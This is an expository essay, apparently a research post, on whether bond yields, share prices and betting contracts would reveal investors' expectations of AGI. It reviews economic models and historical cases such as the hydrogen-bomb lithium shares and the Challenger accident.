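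The 2023 argument was about long-term bonds, where a convinced minority has even less influence. Suppose some investors think there is a 10% chance each year that money stops mattering, because people are either dead or limitlessly rich, while the rest don't expect this to happen. Suppose also that all investors have logarithmic utility, can trade freely, and expect the same ordinary growth for as long as money matters.

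Under these assumptions, the price of a bond is an average of what it would be worth if everybody agreed with each investor in turn. The weights are the investors' shares of current consumption. Consider again the $44 bond that pays $100 in thirty years. For a believer, the chance that the payment will still be of any use is e^(−0.1 × 30), or about 5%. If everybody agreed with her, the bond would cost about $2.20. If believers account for a share *w* of consumption, the yield rises by

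−ln(1 − w(1 − e^(−0.1 × 30))) / 30

which gives the following figures (with interest compounded continuously).

| Believers' share of consumption | Price of the bond | Rise in the yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $44.30 | none |
| 2% | $43.50 | 6 basis points |
| 10% | $40.10 | 33 basis points |
| 20% | $35.90 | 70 basis points |
| 50% | $23.30 | 2.1 percentage points |
| 100% | $2.20 | 10 percentage points |

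Even a rise of 70 basis points would be hard to attribute to AI, because yields moved so much in 2022. If people who expect AGI accounted for half of all consumption, they would raise the yield only about a fifth as much as if everyone expected it.

This is because a bond can't be worth less than nothing. Once believers value it at almost zero, becoming more convinced can't lower the average much further. If people with 2% of consumption were certain that the world would end next year, the 30-year yield would rise by about 7 basis points instead of 6. The contract that pays if AGI arrives is different, because a believer might value it at many times what everyone else does.

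Weighting investors by consumption instead of wealth makes a large difference. Chow and colleagues assumed 1% impatience. At that rate, an investor with logarithmic utility would spend about 1% of her wealth each year if she expected nothing unusual, but about 11% if she saw a 10% yearly chance that money would stop mattering. Believers with 2% of all wealth would then account for about 18% of consumption, and the yield would rise by about 64 basis points rather than 6. So a small minority could noticeably affect yields if its members spent their money as fast as they should under the theory.

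Investors who expect AGI soon probably do not spend enough to move prices. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* agrees that a savvy investor with this expectation would consume more, but argues that no individual can increase their consumption enough. A billionaire would have to spend $110 million on herself or give it away every year. If a believer goes on living much as before, her influence on prices is closer to her share of ordinary spending.

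Much of the world's money is also invested by people who don't own it. One commenter on the 2023 post noted that a pension fund manager who expected AGI would gain little personally by selling the fund's long-term bonds. She might sell her own, but that would hardly affect prices. Another wrote that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that could last for years. An employee who wanted to bet on AGI this way would have to leave and persuade somebody else to provide hundreds of millions of dollars. Counting the money that believers manage would therefore overstate their influence on prices, perhaps by a lot.

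### Risk tolerance and short selling in the share market

Shulman expected the belief to affect share prices before bond yields, if it affected prices at all. A share has no fixed maximum payment, so believers can value it far more highly than others do. But wealth may be the wrong measure of believers' influence on share prices too.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz include a type of trader whose appetite for risk doesn't depend on how rich she is. The size of her bet depends on her risk tolerance, and two such traders with very different fortunes but the same tolerance have the same effect on the price. Economists often use traders of this type to study shares. If a trader expects a share to be worth *v*, and thinks of its possible values as a bell curve with variance *s*², then she wants to hold

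(v − price) / (r × s²)

shares, where *r* is her aversion to risk. The price is then an average of everyone's *v*, less a discount for bearing the risk. The weight on each person's view is 1/(r × s²), so it is larger for people who are bold and for people who are sure of themselves.

Suppose that sceptics think a chipmaker's share is worth $100 and believers think it is worth $300. Ignoring the discount for risk, the price is $104 if believers have 2% of the total weight, and about $112 if they are also three times as bold. But believers have reason to be less certain than sceptics about the value of any particular company, since a competitor might build AGI first or a government might take the profits. If their range of possible values is twice as wide, their weight falls to a quarter of what it was, and the price is only about $103 even if they are bold. A small minority would therefore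 have much influence on share prices only if its boldness outweighed this uncertainty.

This view assumes that sceptics can go on selling as the price rises. Once they have sold the shares they own, they have to sell short. Miller (1977), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion*, argued that if they can't, the optimists set the price. An investor who thinks a share is slightly overpriced then behaves the same as one who thinks it is worthless, because neither owns any. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that the price can go higher still, because an investor may pay more than she thinks the company's future dividends are worth if she expects to resell the share to somebody more optimistic.

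These models describe the world that Shah asked for, in which a minority sets the price and the majority cannot respond, only if the minority is rich enough to own every share for sale. Harrison and Kreps assume that each group of investors has enough money to do this. Suppose that nobody can borrow or sell short, and that in January 2023 sceptics valued the four technology companies at $6 trillion while believers valued them at $18 trillion. Believers with $1 trillion would have bought a sixth of the shares at the sceptics' price. The sceptics would still have owned the rest and would have sold more at any price above $6 trillion, so the price would not have moved. Believers with $9 trillion could have bought every share, raising the companies' market value to $9 trillion.

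The threshold is lower if some owners never sell. If founders and index funds held half of the shares regardless of price, believers would need only $3 trillion to buy the rest. Above that, each additional dollar they invested would add two dollars to the companies' market value, which is one way to get the large effects that Shulman's critic had in mind. But $1 trillion would still not have been enough. In practice, investors can also short the shares of a company as large as Microsoft fairly easily.

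A minority has a better chance of setting the price of a private company, because hardly anyone can sell its shares short. According to one commenter, OpenAI was valued at about $30 billion in January 2023. Shulman's believers had enough money to buy it thirty times over, although the company would have had to agree to the sale. The same commenter tried to convince a friend in private equity that OpenAI was worth more. The friend did not directly dispute the case for short timelines, but doubted that OpenAI would keep the profits when Google, Meta and Anthropic were close behind. So even where believers could set the price, it would depend on their opinion of the company as well as of AGI.

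For bonds, limits on short selling have the opposite effect, because the believers are the ones who think bonds are overpriced. If they cannot sell short or borrow, the most they can do is own no bonds. The sceptics then set the price, and the yield may rise even less than the 6 basis points free trading would produce.

### Few convinced investors or many slightly persuaded ones

Even if believers move a price noticeably, one cannot tell from the price alone how many believers there are. The contract would also cost 3.9 cents if everyone thought the chance of AGI was 3.9%, or if people with 3.9% of the money were certain of it and everyone else gave it no chance. Manski found the same problem with his risk-neutral traders, because one cannot infer from the price how widely their beliefs differ.

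Under logarithmic utility, comparing bonds of different maturities cannot show whether a minority of investors is fully convinced or all investors are partly convinced. Suppose people with 20% of consumption see a 10% yearly chance that money stops mattering, and everyone else expects nothing to happen. Yields then rise by about 135 basis points on a ten-year bond and 70 on a thirty-year bond. The effect is smaller on the longer bond because the believers spend their money early, so sceptics own a growing share of what remains. Yields would be the same at every maturity if all investors instead saw a 20% probability that the believers' theory is right and an 80% probability that nothing will happen.

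Combining a price with a survey can narrow the range of beliefs that traders might hold. Before the 2004 election, polls found that 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz used this together with the 55-cent price to estimate how much opinions differed. If beliefs followed a bell curve and traders had logarithmic utility, the standard deviation of beliefs was 16 percentage points. With fixed bets like those in Manski's model, it was 28. The estimated average belief barely changed between the two, but the estimated disagreement nearly doubled, even with a price near 50 cents and thousands of poll responses.

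The amounts that people hold give a more direct clue to whether the price reflects a widely shared view or a convinced minority. If every investor thought the chance of AGI was 3.9%, nobody would want to buy or sell the contract at 3.9 cents. If the same price came from 2% of investors who were convinced AGI was coming, they would have put almost half of their money into the contract.

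## The view that bond yields would not show AGI expectations even if they were common

The interest-rate formula treats the whole economy as one person who gets richer when the economy does, but actual bondholders may not get richer. If output grows by 11% a year and everyone shares in it, the formula with 1% impatience and a γ of 1 gives a real rate of 12%. But by the same formula, a saver who expects to lose her job to AI, and to spend 1% less each year as a result, would lend at 0%. If enough bond buyers are like her, yields could stay low even though all of them expect AGI.

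Economists who have modelled this and similar possibilities disagree even about whether rates would rise or fall, and so do practitioners. PIMCO, which manages bond funds, notes that a growing share of central bankers expect AI to raise the neutral rate (the real short-term rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy), but PIMCO itself thinks AI may well lower it. Robeco's *Divergent* reports a University of Chicago poll from February 2026 in which nearly 60% of economists expected a negligible effect.

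### A race to own capital

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds that rates would rise much further than Chow and colleagues predicted. His households all start with the same wealth and the same timelines. When transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. Firms go on paying for labour, but they pay whoever controls the AI. A household's share of that income depends on how much capital it owns on the day AI arrives, in proportion to

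(its capital / average capital)^λ

If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more of the income. If λ is 0, wealth makes no difference, and the model is equivalent to Chow and colleagues' model without the risk of extinction.

A dollar of capital therefore earns its ordinary return and also gives its owner a slightly larger claim on everybody's future wages. Lenders give up that claim, so they demand extra interest to make up for it. The extra interest is larger when AI is more likely to arrive soon and when λ is higher. Maresca calculates first-year interest rates for Cotra's timelines and for those on the forecasting site Metaculus, which give AI a higher probability of arriving in the next few years.

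| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

If Maresca is right, low yields are even stronger evidence against a widespread belief in AGI than Chow and colleagues claimed. Without the race, one-year rates stay near 3%; with it, they more than triple. (In practice central banks largely control one-year rates, and the model has no central bank.)

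The model also implies that households save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls "admittedly extreme". No household gains from this, because they all save equally and end up with equal shares. Without the race, they would consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only capital counts towards a household's share. If bonds counted too, lending would bring the same advantage as owning capital, and lenders would not need extra interest. The interest rate would then equal the ordinary return on capital, which falls as savings grow, so the same race would lower rates instead of raising them.

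### Workers who can only lend

Maresca's 2026 paper starts from the same fear of losing wages but reaches the opposite result. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall a little at every maturity, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

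Some households in this model live on wages and have no access to risky investments, according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, a newsletter that quotes the paper. They save more in "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", and their savings go into safe assets, which pushes the safe rate down. In the 2025 model everyone can buy capital, so the same fear makes people reluctant to lend. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

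The people in the second model may not have much influence on actual bond yields, since people who own few shares usually own few Treasury bonds. The mechanism is more plausible if pension funds and insurers, which lend on behalf of workers, respond to the same fear. Another difficulty is that anyone who could borrow at the safe rate would expect to earn more than 20% a year by buying shares, so either the risk must put them off or they must be unable to borrow.

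PIMCO makes a similar argument without a formal model. It expects households at risk of losing their jobs to save more and buy safe assets. In the late 1990s, by contrast, new technology raised incomes widely, and estimates of the neutral rate rose with productivity growth.

Even the prospect of 30% annual growth need not outweigh such an effect on the yield of a long-term bond. The investor described earlier, who sees a 50% chance that growth stays at 2% and a 50% chance that it jumps to 30% after twenty years, would want a yield of about 5.1% on a thirty-year bond. She might instead give the jump a 30% chance and assign the other 20% to a third future, in which AI makes other people rich and leaves her with a third of what she would have spent under ordinary growth. The promise of a dollar in thirty years is worth 41 cents to her today if growth stays ordinary, about 2 cents if she becomes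 rich, and 122 cents if she becomes poor. The average, weighted by probability, is about 45 cents, so she would accept a yield of 2.6%. That is less than the 3% she would want if she were certain that growth would stay at 2%, even though she still sees a 50% chance of AGI.

Even faster growth would hardly change her answer, because a dollar is already worth almost nothing to her in the future where she is rich. The bond's price depends mostly on the chance that she will be poor.

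Uncertainty about the economy as a whole also lowers rates, but it is less able to offset the effect of 30% growth. Wachter and Wachter find that expected long-term growth of about 7%, with substantial risk, raises the safe rate by only half a point. Under the formula with a γ of 1 and no uncertainty, going from 2% to 7% growth would add five points. With a γ of 2, however, the standard deviation of growth would have to be about 53 points to cancel the effect of a rise from 2% to 30% growth, if growth follows a bell curve. The economy would then have a more than one-in-four chance of shrinking in any given year. Chow and colleagues conceded in 2023 that a sufficiently risky shock could lower rates, and this calculation suggests how risky it would have to be.

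### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) examines how the same fear affects share prices. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper. He warns in the preface that one proposition, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written, but the results on share prices don't depend on it.

The typical investor in the model sees a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves her share of it, so her own spending falls by a quarter. With Chen's γ of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to her. AI companies' share of all dividends grows from 15% to 32%, so their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. AI shares pay out most when she most needs the money, so she will pay more for them. They are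 only partial insurance, because founders and early investors own much of the AI capital and she cannot buy it from them.

If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of such leaps would cause extinction, these multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because insurance has no value to investors who don't survive. High prices for AI shares could therefore partly reflect fear, although Chen acknowledges that the comparison with actual share indexes is imperfect.

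Chen's assumptions imply a safe interest rate, though he does not report one. Without AI, the rate is 12.8%, which is absurdly high. With a 1% yearly chance of a leap and no extinction risk, it falls to 10.4%. These levels are not useful for estimating actual yields, but the rate moves in the same direction as in Maresca's second model.

Chen also considers a much larger leap, in which the economy grows tenfold and the investor's spending halves. If the leap has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it happens, the implied safe rate is about 5.3%. He then supposes that the government taxes 30% of AI owners' consumption after the leap, wastes more than a quarter of the revenue, and passes on the rest. Even so, the investor's spending would rise to 3.5 times its earlier level. An investor who expected this would no longer value bonds as protection, and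 the implied safe rate would be about 13.3%, slightly higher than without AI.

The fear of becoming poor can keep yields low at any rate of growth, but only if investors expect to be shut out of nearly all the gains. The faster the economy grows, the smaller the share a government would need to redistribute to make everyone better off. Anyone who predicts low yields at 30% growth is therefore partly predicting that governments will redistribute very little, or that investors will fear this.

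### Wealthy savers and safer government debt

Low rates could also come from the people who gain. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, AI takes over workers' tasks and shifts income towards owners of capital. They value wealth for its own sake, so they save more of their income as they get richer, and the extra saving lowers the interest rate. Once the economy has settled, the rate is

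ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the capital owners' wealth, and θ measures how much they value being wealthy.

This describes the economy after the AI capital is in place. While firms are still building it, optimism about AI raises demand for investment, and Caballero finds that the real interest rate rises as capital owners postpone spending to pay for construction. An investor who foresaw both phases would expect higher short-term rates for some years and lower ones later, and a thirty-year yield would average the two. In his main case the optimism later proves excessive, so higher yields during the boom would be a sign that investors expected a lot from AI but poor evidence that they were right.

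The effect is also limited, because the settled rate cannot fall by more than the rate of impatience, ρ. That is one percentage point if ρ is 1%, as Chow and colleagues assume. Caballero's economy has stopped growing by the time the rate settles, so his result gives little reason to expect low yields if investors foresee decades of 30% growth.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from the premise that the government must repay bondholders out of future surpluses, meaning taxes minus all spending except interest. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but reduce mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth should have the opposite effect and make the debt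 safer.

They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of federal debt, which was $32.1 trillion. An extra half point would add $6.5 trillion and hold the debt near 124% of yearly output in 2055, instead of 172%. Their article gives two figures for how far ordinary Treasury yields would fall in the first case, 70 and 101 basis points. The larger one breaks down as follows:

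- 39 points from lower expected inflation;
- 44 points from a lower term premium, the extra yield that investors want for committing their money for a long time;
- 17 points from a higher value placed on the bonds' safety and liquidity.

The first part would not affect TIPS yields, because TIPS already protect investors from inflation. Kung and colleagues also let the real interest rate rise roughly one for one with growth in the long run, as in the standard formula with γ = 1. Yields fall in their account because investors need less compensation for risk. That compensation may have room to fall, since Lustig's *America's Risky Debt* (2026) argues that the premium investors once paid for the safety of Treasuries has eroded.

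Congress could undo the effect by cutting taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. PIMCO adds that the argument leaves out transfer payments, which would likely rise if AI put many people out of work.

Even if Congress left the money alone, safer debt could not keep yields low at 30% growth. A bond never pays more than it promises, so once investors are confident of repayment and unworried about inflation, more growth cannot make it safer, but would still raise the real rate. If yields fell 70 basis points for every tenth of a point of extra growth, a 5% yield would reach zero with only 0.7 points, so the estimate cannot hold far beyond the small changes that the three economists studied. They proposed the mechanism to explain why yields had fallen around releases of new AI models, and it is a reasonable candidate explanation for the effect of news that changes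 expected growth by a tenth of a point.

### Better goods and more goods

Nicholas Decker's objection, which Marginal Revolution reported in January 2025, applies even if everyone shares equally in the gains. Economic growth can mean more of the same goods or better goods. If AI mainly improves the quality of goods, people may save more now to buy the better goods later, which would lower interest rates.

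Whether it does depends on γ. Suppose that people spend C dollars a year and that each dollar buys goods of quality Q, so that their standard of living is Q × C. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to

Q^(1−γ) × C^(−γ)

Better goods make each dollar more useful, but they also make people better off and so less in need of another dollar. With a γ of 1, the two effects cancel. If spending grows by 2% a year and quality by 28%, with 1% impatience, the interest rate is 3%, the same as if quality never changed. With a γ of 0.5 the rate is −12%, and with a γ of 2 it is 33%. Decker's conclusion that rates would fall therefore requires a γ below 1, at least in this simple model. The estimates of Chow and colleagues averaged 0.53, which weakens their case that rates would rise.

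These rates are not adjusted for quality, however. If official statisticians counted the improvement in full, they would record it as prices falling by 28% a year, and the real rate with a γ of 1 would again be 31%. TIPS yields might still be low, because the Treasury repays at least the original principal when a TIPS matures, however far prices have fallen. They might also be low because investors expect the price index to miss much of the improvement, which is quite possible for goods that don't exist yet. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) raised the related problem that no single inflation rate describes everyone's cost of living if AI makes tutoring and medical diagnosis much cheaper but leaves other prices unchanged, and many people avoid AI for years. The real interest rate is then harder to infer.

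Chow and colleagues had already acknowledged that new goods could have this effect. The effect of new goods does not weaken as growth gets faster, unlike the effect on government debt.

### What low yields can still rule out

Nobody has shown which of these effects would dominate, but low yields remain some evidence against a widespread belief in AGI. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that most investors expect 30% growth within a couple of decades. Suppose also that yields would be low 95% of the time if investors did not expect this, and only 5% of the time if they did and the standard formula were right. Low yields should then reduce the 20% to about 1%. If there is a one-in-four chance that a model such as Maresca's second one is right instead, and yields would stay low 95% of the time in that case, the estimate should fall only to about 7%. (These probabilities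 are again only illustrative.)

Low yields are much weaker evidence that investors don't expect growth of about 5%. The formula predicts that yields would rise by about three percentage points, but safer government debt, saving by the wealthy, and ordinary uncertainty could each offset a good part of that rise, so yields could be low even if most investors expected such growth.

Low yields are better evidence that investors do not expect extinction than that they do not expect extraordinary growth, the other future Chow and colleagues considered. The mechanisms that lower yields all make future dollars more valuable to somebody or make repayment more certain, and neither helps a bondholder who expects to be dead. A yearly risk of extinction would therefore still push yields up, as it does in the standard formula.

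## Whether other investors learn from the minority's trades

In the earlier example of a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives, believers with 2% of the money bet nearly half their wealth and raised the price by less than a cent. In that calculation, the sceptics learned nothing from the believers' trades and kept their estimate of the chance of AGI at 3%. If they had taken the buying as a sign that somebody knew something, they would have raised their estimates, and the price could have gone much higher. Much of the argument between Shah and the economists depends on whether sceptics would respond in this way.

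### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, consider investors who have traded until nobody wants to trade any more, and who then each learn something in private. They prove that these investors won't trade again, even though their opinions now differ in new ways. The proof assumes that the investors dislike risk, agree on how to interpret each possible piece of news, and all know that a trade must suit both sides (and know that the others know it, and so on).

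Their example is a bet between two people, which is easier to follow as a bet on a grain harvest. Five kinds of weather are possible, with these probabilities:

| Weather | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

She wins a dollar from him if the harvest is good and pays him a dollar if it is poor. She cannot tell weather 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. He cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the weather is 3. She knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks a good harvest is two-thirds likely. He knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks a poor harvest is two-thirds likely, and both want to bet.

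But each should consider when the other would agree to bet. He would recognise weather 1 and refuse, because a good harvest is then 80% likely. So whenever she can't tell 1 from 2 and he is willing to bet, the weather must be 2, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, he should refuse whenever he can't tell 4 from 5. He would therefore bet only in weather 2 or 3. She has narrowed it down to 3 or 4, so she can infer from his willingness that it is 3, when the odds are even. Although both started out two-thirds confident, neither now has a reason to bet.

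Prices can still move without any trading. Suppose everyone agrees that some news is ten times as likely if AGI is coming as if it is not. The odds implied by the price then rise tenfold, which takes the AGI contract from 3.9 cents to about 29 cents. Now suppose that only the believers read the news this way, while the sceptics think it has nothing to do with AGI. With the same logarithmic traders as before, the price rises only to about 5 cents, and the sceptics sell the believers more contracts. The price moves more than twenty times as far when everyone agrees on what the news means.

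The simplest version of the theorem, which *Learning and belief based trade* summarises, requires investors to start with the same beliefs, but Milgrom and Stokey's version does not. A sceptic who gives AGI a 3% chance and a believer who gives it 50% can satisfy its conditions, as long as they agree on how likely each piece of news would be if AGI were coming and if it were not. So Shah can't show that the theorem doesn't apply just by pointing out that most investors start out doubtful. His argument requires investors to disagree about what the evidence means. If they do, even public news can lead to more trading, as Milgrom and Stokey also show.

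### Why prices reveal only part of what informed traders know

If nobody can profit from private information, it is unclear why anyone would pay to gather it. Milgrom and Stokey raised this question themselves, in a passage that Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) quotes. Grossman and Stiglitz had already proposed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices reveal only part of the information, so that those who pay for it earn something back.

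In their model an asset pays θ + ε. A trader can learn θ at a cost *c*, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Other traders see only the price. They could work out θ from it if nothing else affected the price, but the supply of the asset, *x*, also varies for unrelated reasons. What they can infer from the price is

θ − (aσ²/λ) × (x − average x)

where *a* is traders' aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of ε, and λ is the share of traders who know θ. Everything after the minus sign is noise, and its variance is proportional to 1/λ². If the share of informed traders falls from 20% to 2%, the variance of the noise rises a hundredfold. A price that reflected 80% of the variation in θ would then reflect only about 4%.

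Grossman and Stiglitz also work out how many traders will pay to learn θ. More of them do so until the advantage no longer covers the cost. At that point, the share of the variation in θ that the price reflects is

1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where *n* is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, or how much one can learn compared with how much stays unknown. When information is cheap and settles most of the question, the price reflects nearly all of it. Learning enough about AI research to judge when AGI will arrive takes years, and most of the uncertainty would remain, so *c* is high and *n* is low. If e^(2ac) − 1 is larger than *n*, nobody pays and the price contains no information about θ at all. People who build AI for a living learn about it anyway, but there aren't many of them, and a low λ means a noisy price.

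The model also assumes that uninformed traders have watched the asset long enough to know how its price usually relates to what it later pays. AGI has never arrived, so a sceptical bond trader can't learn from past cases what buying by AI researchers usually means.

### Secret facts and differing interpretations of AGI

Most of the evidence about AGI is public. Anyone can read the research papers, see how models score on tests, and use the products. An AI researcher and a bond trader with different views of the next thirty years usually have access to the same facts. They disagree about whether AI progress will continue, and whether it would raise economic growth to 30% or only improve office software.

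The laboratories do have some secrets. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 five months before Chow and colleagues published their post in January 2023, and released it two months after. Its employees knew when the post appeared that a large improvement was coming. But this secret was about the next product, and other people could disagree about what it implied for economic growth even after using it.

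Other investors would learn little from a laboratory employee's heavy bet on AGI if they think she would have bet the same way whatever she had seen. For example, a sceptic might think that there is a 3% chance of AGI and a 10% chance that the buyer is acting on private results. The sceptic believes that a buyer acting on private results has a 50% chance of making a large purchase if AGI is coming and a 5% chance if it is not, and that any other buyer is a committed believer who would buy regardless. Seeing the purchase should then raise the sceptic's estimate of the chance of AGI only to about 3.1%. If the sceptic were certain that the buyer was acting on private results, the estimate should rise to about 24%. The well-known enthusiasm of people in AI therefore makes it harder for others to learn from their trades.

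The employee would do better to persuade people that she had been pessimistic until last week.

### Lithium shares and the hydrogen bomb

Chow and colleagues' lithium example comes from the economist Armen Alchian, who used share prices to work out what the American hydrogen bomb contained. He was then at RAND, a research organisation that advised the military, and RAND suppressed his paper. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from newspaper records.

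In June 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to produce lithium as a possible bomb fuel, and on 1 March 1954 the United States tested its first lithium-fuelled bomb. The few people who knew this secret could easily have traded on it by buying shares in the Lithium Corporation of America, a small company whose share price moved as follows.

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| Low in mid-September 1953 | $3.50 |
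| 31 December 1953 | $5.13 |
| 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the test | $8.88 |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.13 |
| 31 March 1954 | $11.38 |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 |

The 461% rise that Chow and colleagues cite covers the whole of 1954. The shares had already gained 73% in the two months before the test, which Newhard takes as a sign of inside information. Lithium's use was not a complete secret either, since *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that the metal might go into hydrogen bombs. The other three companies in Newhard's comparison gained 61% to 64% in 1954, when the Dow Jones index gained 43%, although Chow and colleagues wrote that the shares of other metal producers stayed flat.

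Lithium's rise still stands out, but it fits the no-trade theorem poorly. Under the theorem, the price would have jumped once and stayed there, whereas it climbed for most of a year. Newhard attributes this to information leaking out slowly. Growing demand is another possible explanation, because the company's sales doubled in 1955 and again in 1956. An investor who had heard that the government was buying a lot of lithium would have bought the shares without knowing what the lithium was for. The shares did not reach $13 until three weeks after the test, and by the end of the year they had more than doubled again. Alchian's account makes the case look cleaner than it was, because he remembered the price reaching about $13 in December and settling down after the test.

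### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Four large companies had built and serviced the shuttle. It took until June for a presidential commission to blame the seals in the booster rockets made by one of them, Morton Thiokol. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, found that Thiokol's shares had fallen 12% by the close on the day of the accident, while the other three companies' shares had fallen only 2% to 3%.

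In this case too, a few people knew something secret. A NASA analyst had warned about the seals in July 1985, and Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching that morning because of the cold. They could have sold Thiokol's shares or bought the other companies', but hardly anyone can have made much money. Sellers who got out of Thiokol before the New York Stock Exchange halted trading at 11:52 avoided losses of at most about $114,000, while the company lost about $200 million in value that day. Someone who bought the other three companies' shares as they fell and sold them at the end of the day would have made 0.5%, less than the market's gain of 1.1%. The no-trade theorem predicts roughly this result, a large change in price with hardly any profit.

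Information Transfer Economics' *Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016) suggests instead that Thiokol fell further simply because it depended more on NASA. The agency accounted for 18% of Thiokol's sales, compared with 9% to 12% for the others. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would explain a fall of about 4.5%, well short of Thiokol's 12% fall. But prices in the first hour singled out Thiokol less clearly than closing prices did. At their lowest points, the other three companies had fallen between 5% and 9%, and Thiokol was down only 6% when its shares started trading again. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, a separate study, claims only that investors had identified Thiokol within days.

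Maloney and Mulherin could not find out how the information reached the price. Company insiders reported no sales that day, but engineers did not have to report any they made. Analysts at several brokerages later called the fall an overreaction, but two months after the accident the shares had still not caught up with those of the other three firms.

After the Challenger explosion, other investors had good reason to learn from whoever was selling. Someone desperate to sell shares in one of four similar companies within minutes might well have known which part had failed, and everyone expected an inquiry to settle the matter. Investors have no comparable reason to think that someone who sells thirty-year bonds because of AGI has inside knowledge.

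### Subprime mortgages, the pandemic and the 2020 election

The minorities in the next three cases had no secret. They interpreted public facts differently from most people.

In 2005 a few hedge fund managers, including Michael Burry, concluded that Americans with poor credit would default on their mortgages in large numbers once house prices stopped rising. They had read loan documents that other investors could also obtain. Since they could not easily short the mortgage bonds, they bought credit default swaps, which work like insurance against default. The sellers of this insurance did not infer that the buyers knew something. Banks found so many investors willing to insure the bonds for a yearly fee that they packaged the insurance into new securities and sold those too. An index of such contracts started trading in January 2006, and even its riskier parts stayed near full value for months.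 The prices of those parts collapsed in early 2007, when borrowers were visibly failing to pay and lenders were reporting losses.

Shares took about a month to react to the coronavirus. China closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January 2020, and some people concluded from the published case numbers that the virus would spread around the world. Anyone with a brokerage account could easily have acted on this by selling shares or buying options that paid off if the market fell. Yet the S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February. It fell more than 3% on 24 February, after Italy reported a large outbreak over the weekend, and by 23 March it was 34% below its record.

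The stock market's slow reaction to COVID-19 in early 2020 is weaker evidence that investors overlooked the risk than people often suggest. Health authorities had contained SARS, a related virus, in 2003, so most investors may have reasonably expected them to contain this one too. If investors had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% and expected it to cut share prices by 34%, prices would have fallen by only about 3%, which nobody could have distinguished from ordinary movements.

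News organisations called the 2020 American presidential election for Joe Biden on 7 November, but weeks later a betting contract that paid $1 if Donald Trump won still cost around 10 cents. The court rulings against Trump were public, but his supporters read them differently from other bettors. The price approached zero only as Congress prepared to certify the result in early January.

Shulman, who made money on these bets, pointed out that winning left the informed bettors with only slightly more money for correcting the next mistake. Someone who paid 90 cents for the opposite contract earned 11%. At that rate, she would have to stake all her money on each of about 22 bets in a row, and win them all, to multiply it by ten. A minority that is right can therefore have little money to trade with for a long time, even if it never loses.

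In all three cases, believers could trade before the price moved, though this was harder in some than in others. Other investors mostly sold them what they wanted to buy, and changed their minds when borrowers defaulted, hospitals filled up, or Congress was about to meet.

### The Citrini essay

In February 2026, Citrini published an essay, written as a memo from June 2028, that described a future in which companies replace office workers with AI. The workers who lose their jobs spend less, so companies automate further to cut costs. Citrini called the result "ghost GDP", because output keeps growing while income from work almost disappears.

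The scenario contained no new facts. In the Mercatus Center interview, the host, David Beckworth, said that the stock market had "allegedly" fallen in response, and that the timing was consistent with that. Halperin took this as a sign of how forward-looking markets are, since the average payment from shares is perhaps 10 or 20 years away. He was not convinced by the scenario's economics, because whatever the economy produces is income to somebody.

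If the essay did cause the fall, the episode also counts against the view that prices already reflected everything public. Investors could have imagined this future in January, and if prices had already reflected that possibility, a well-written description of it should not have lowered them. Many investors may never have considered it, or some who found it silly may have sold because they expected other readers to sell. However, timing alone is weak evidence that the essay caused the fall, since shares often fall for reasons that nobody identifies.

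Investors also read the essay itself and did not have to infer anything from a minority's trades, which was the route the 2023 argument was about. A published argument may bring a belief about AI into prices faster, because it gives the majority reasons, while trades show only that somebody is buying.

### How people chose these cases

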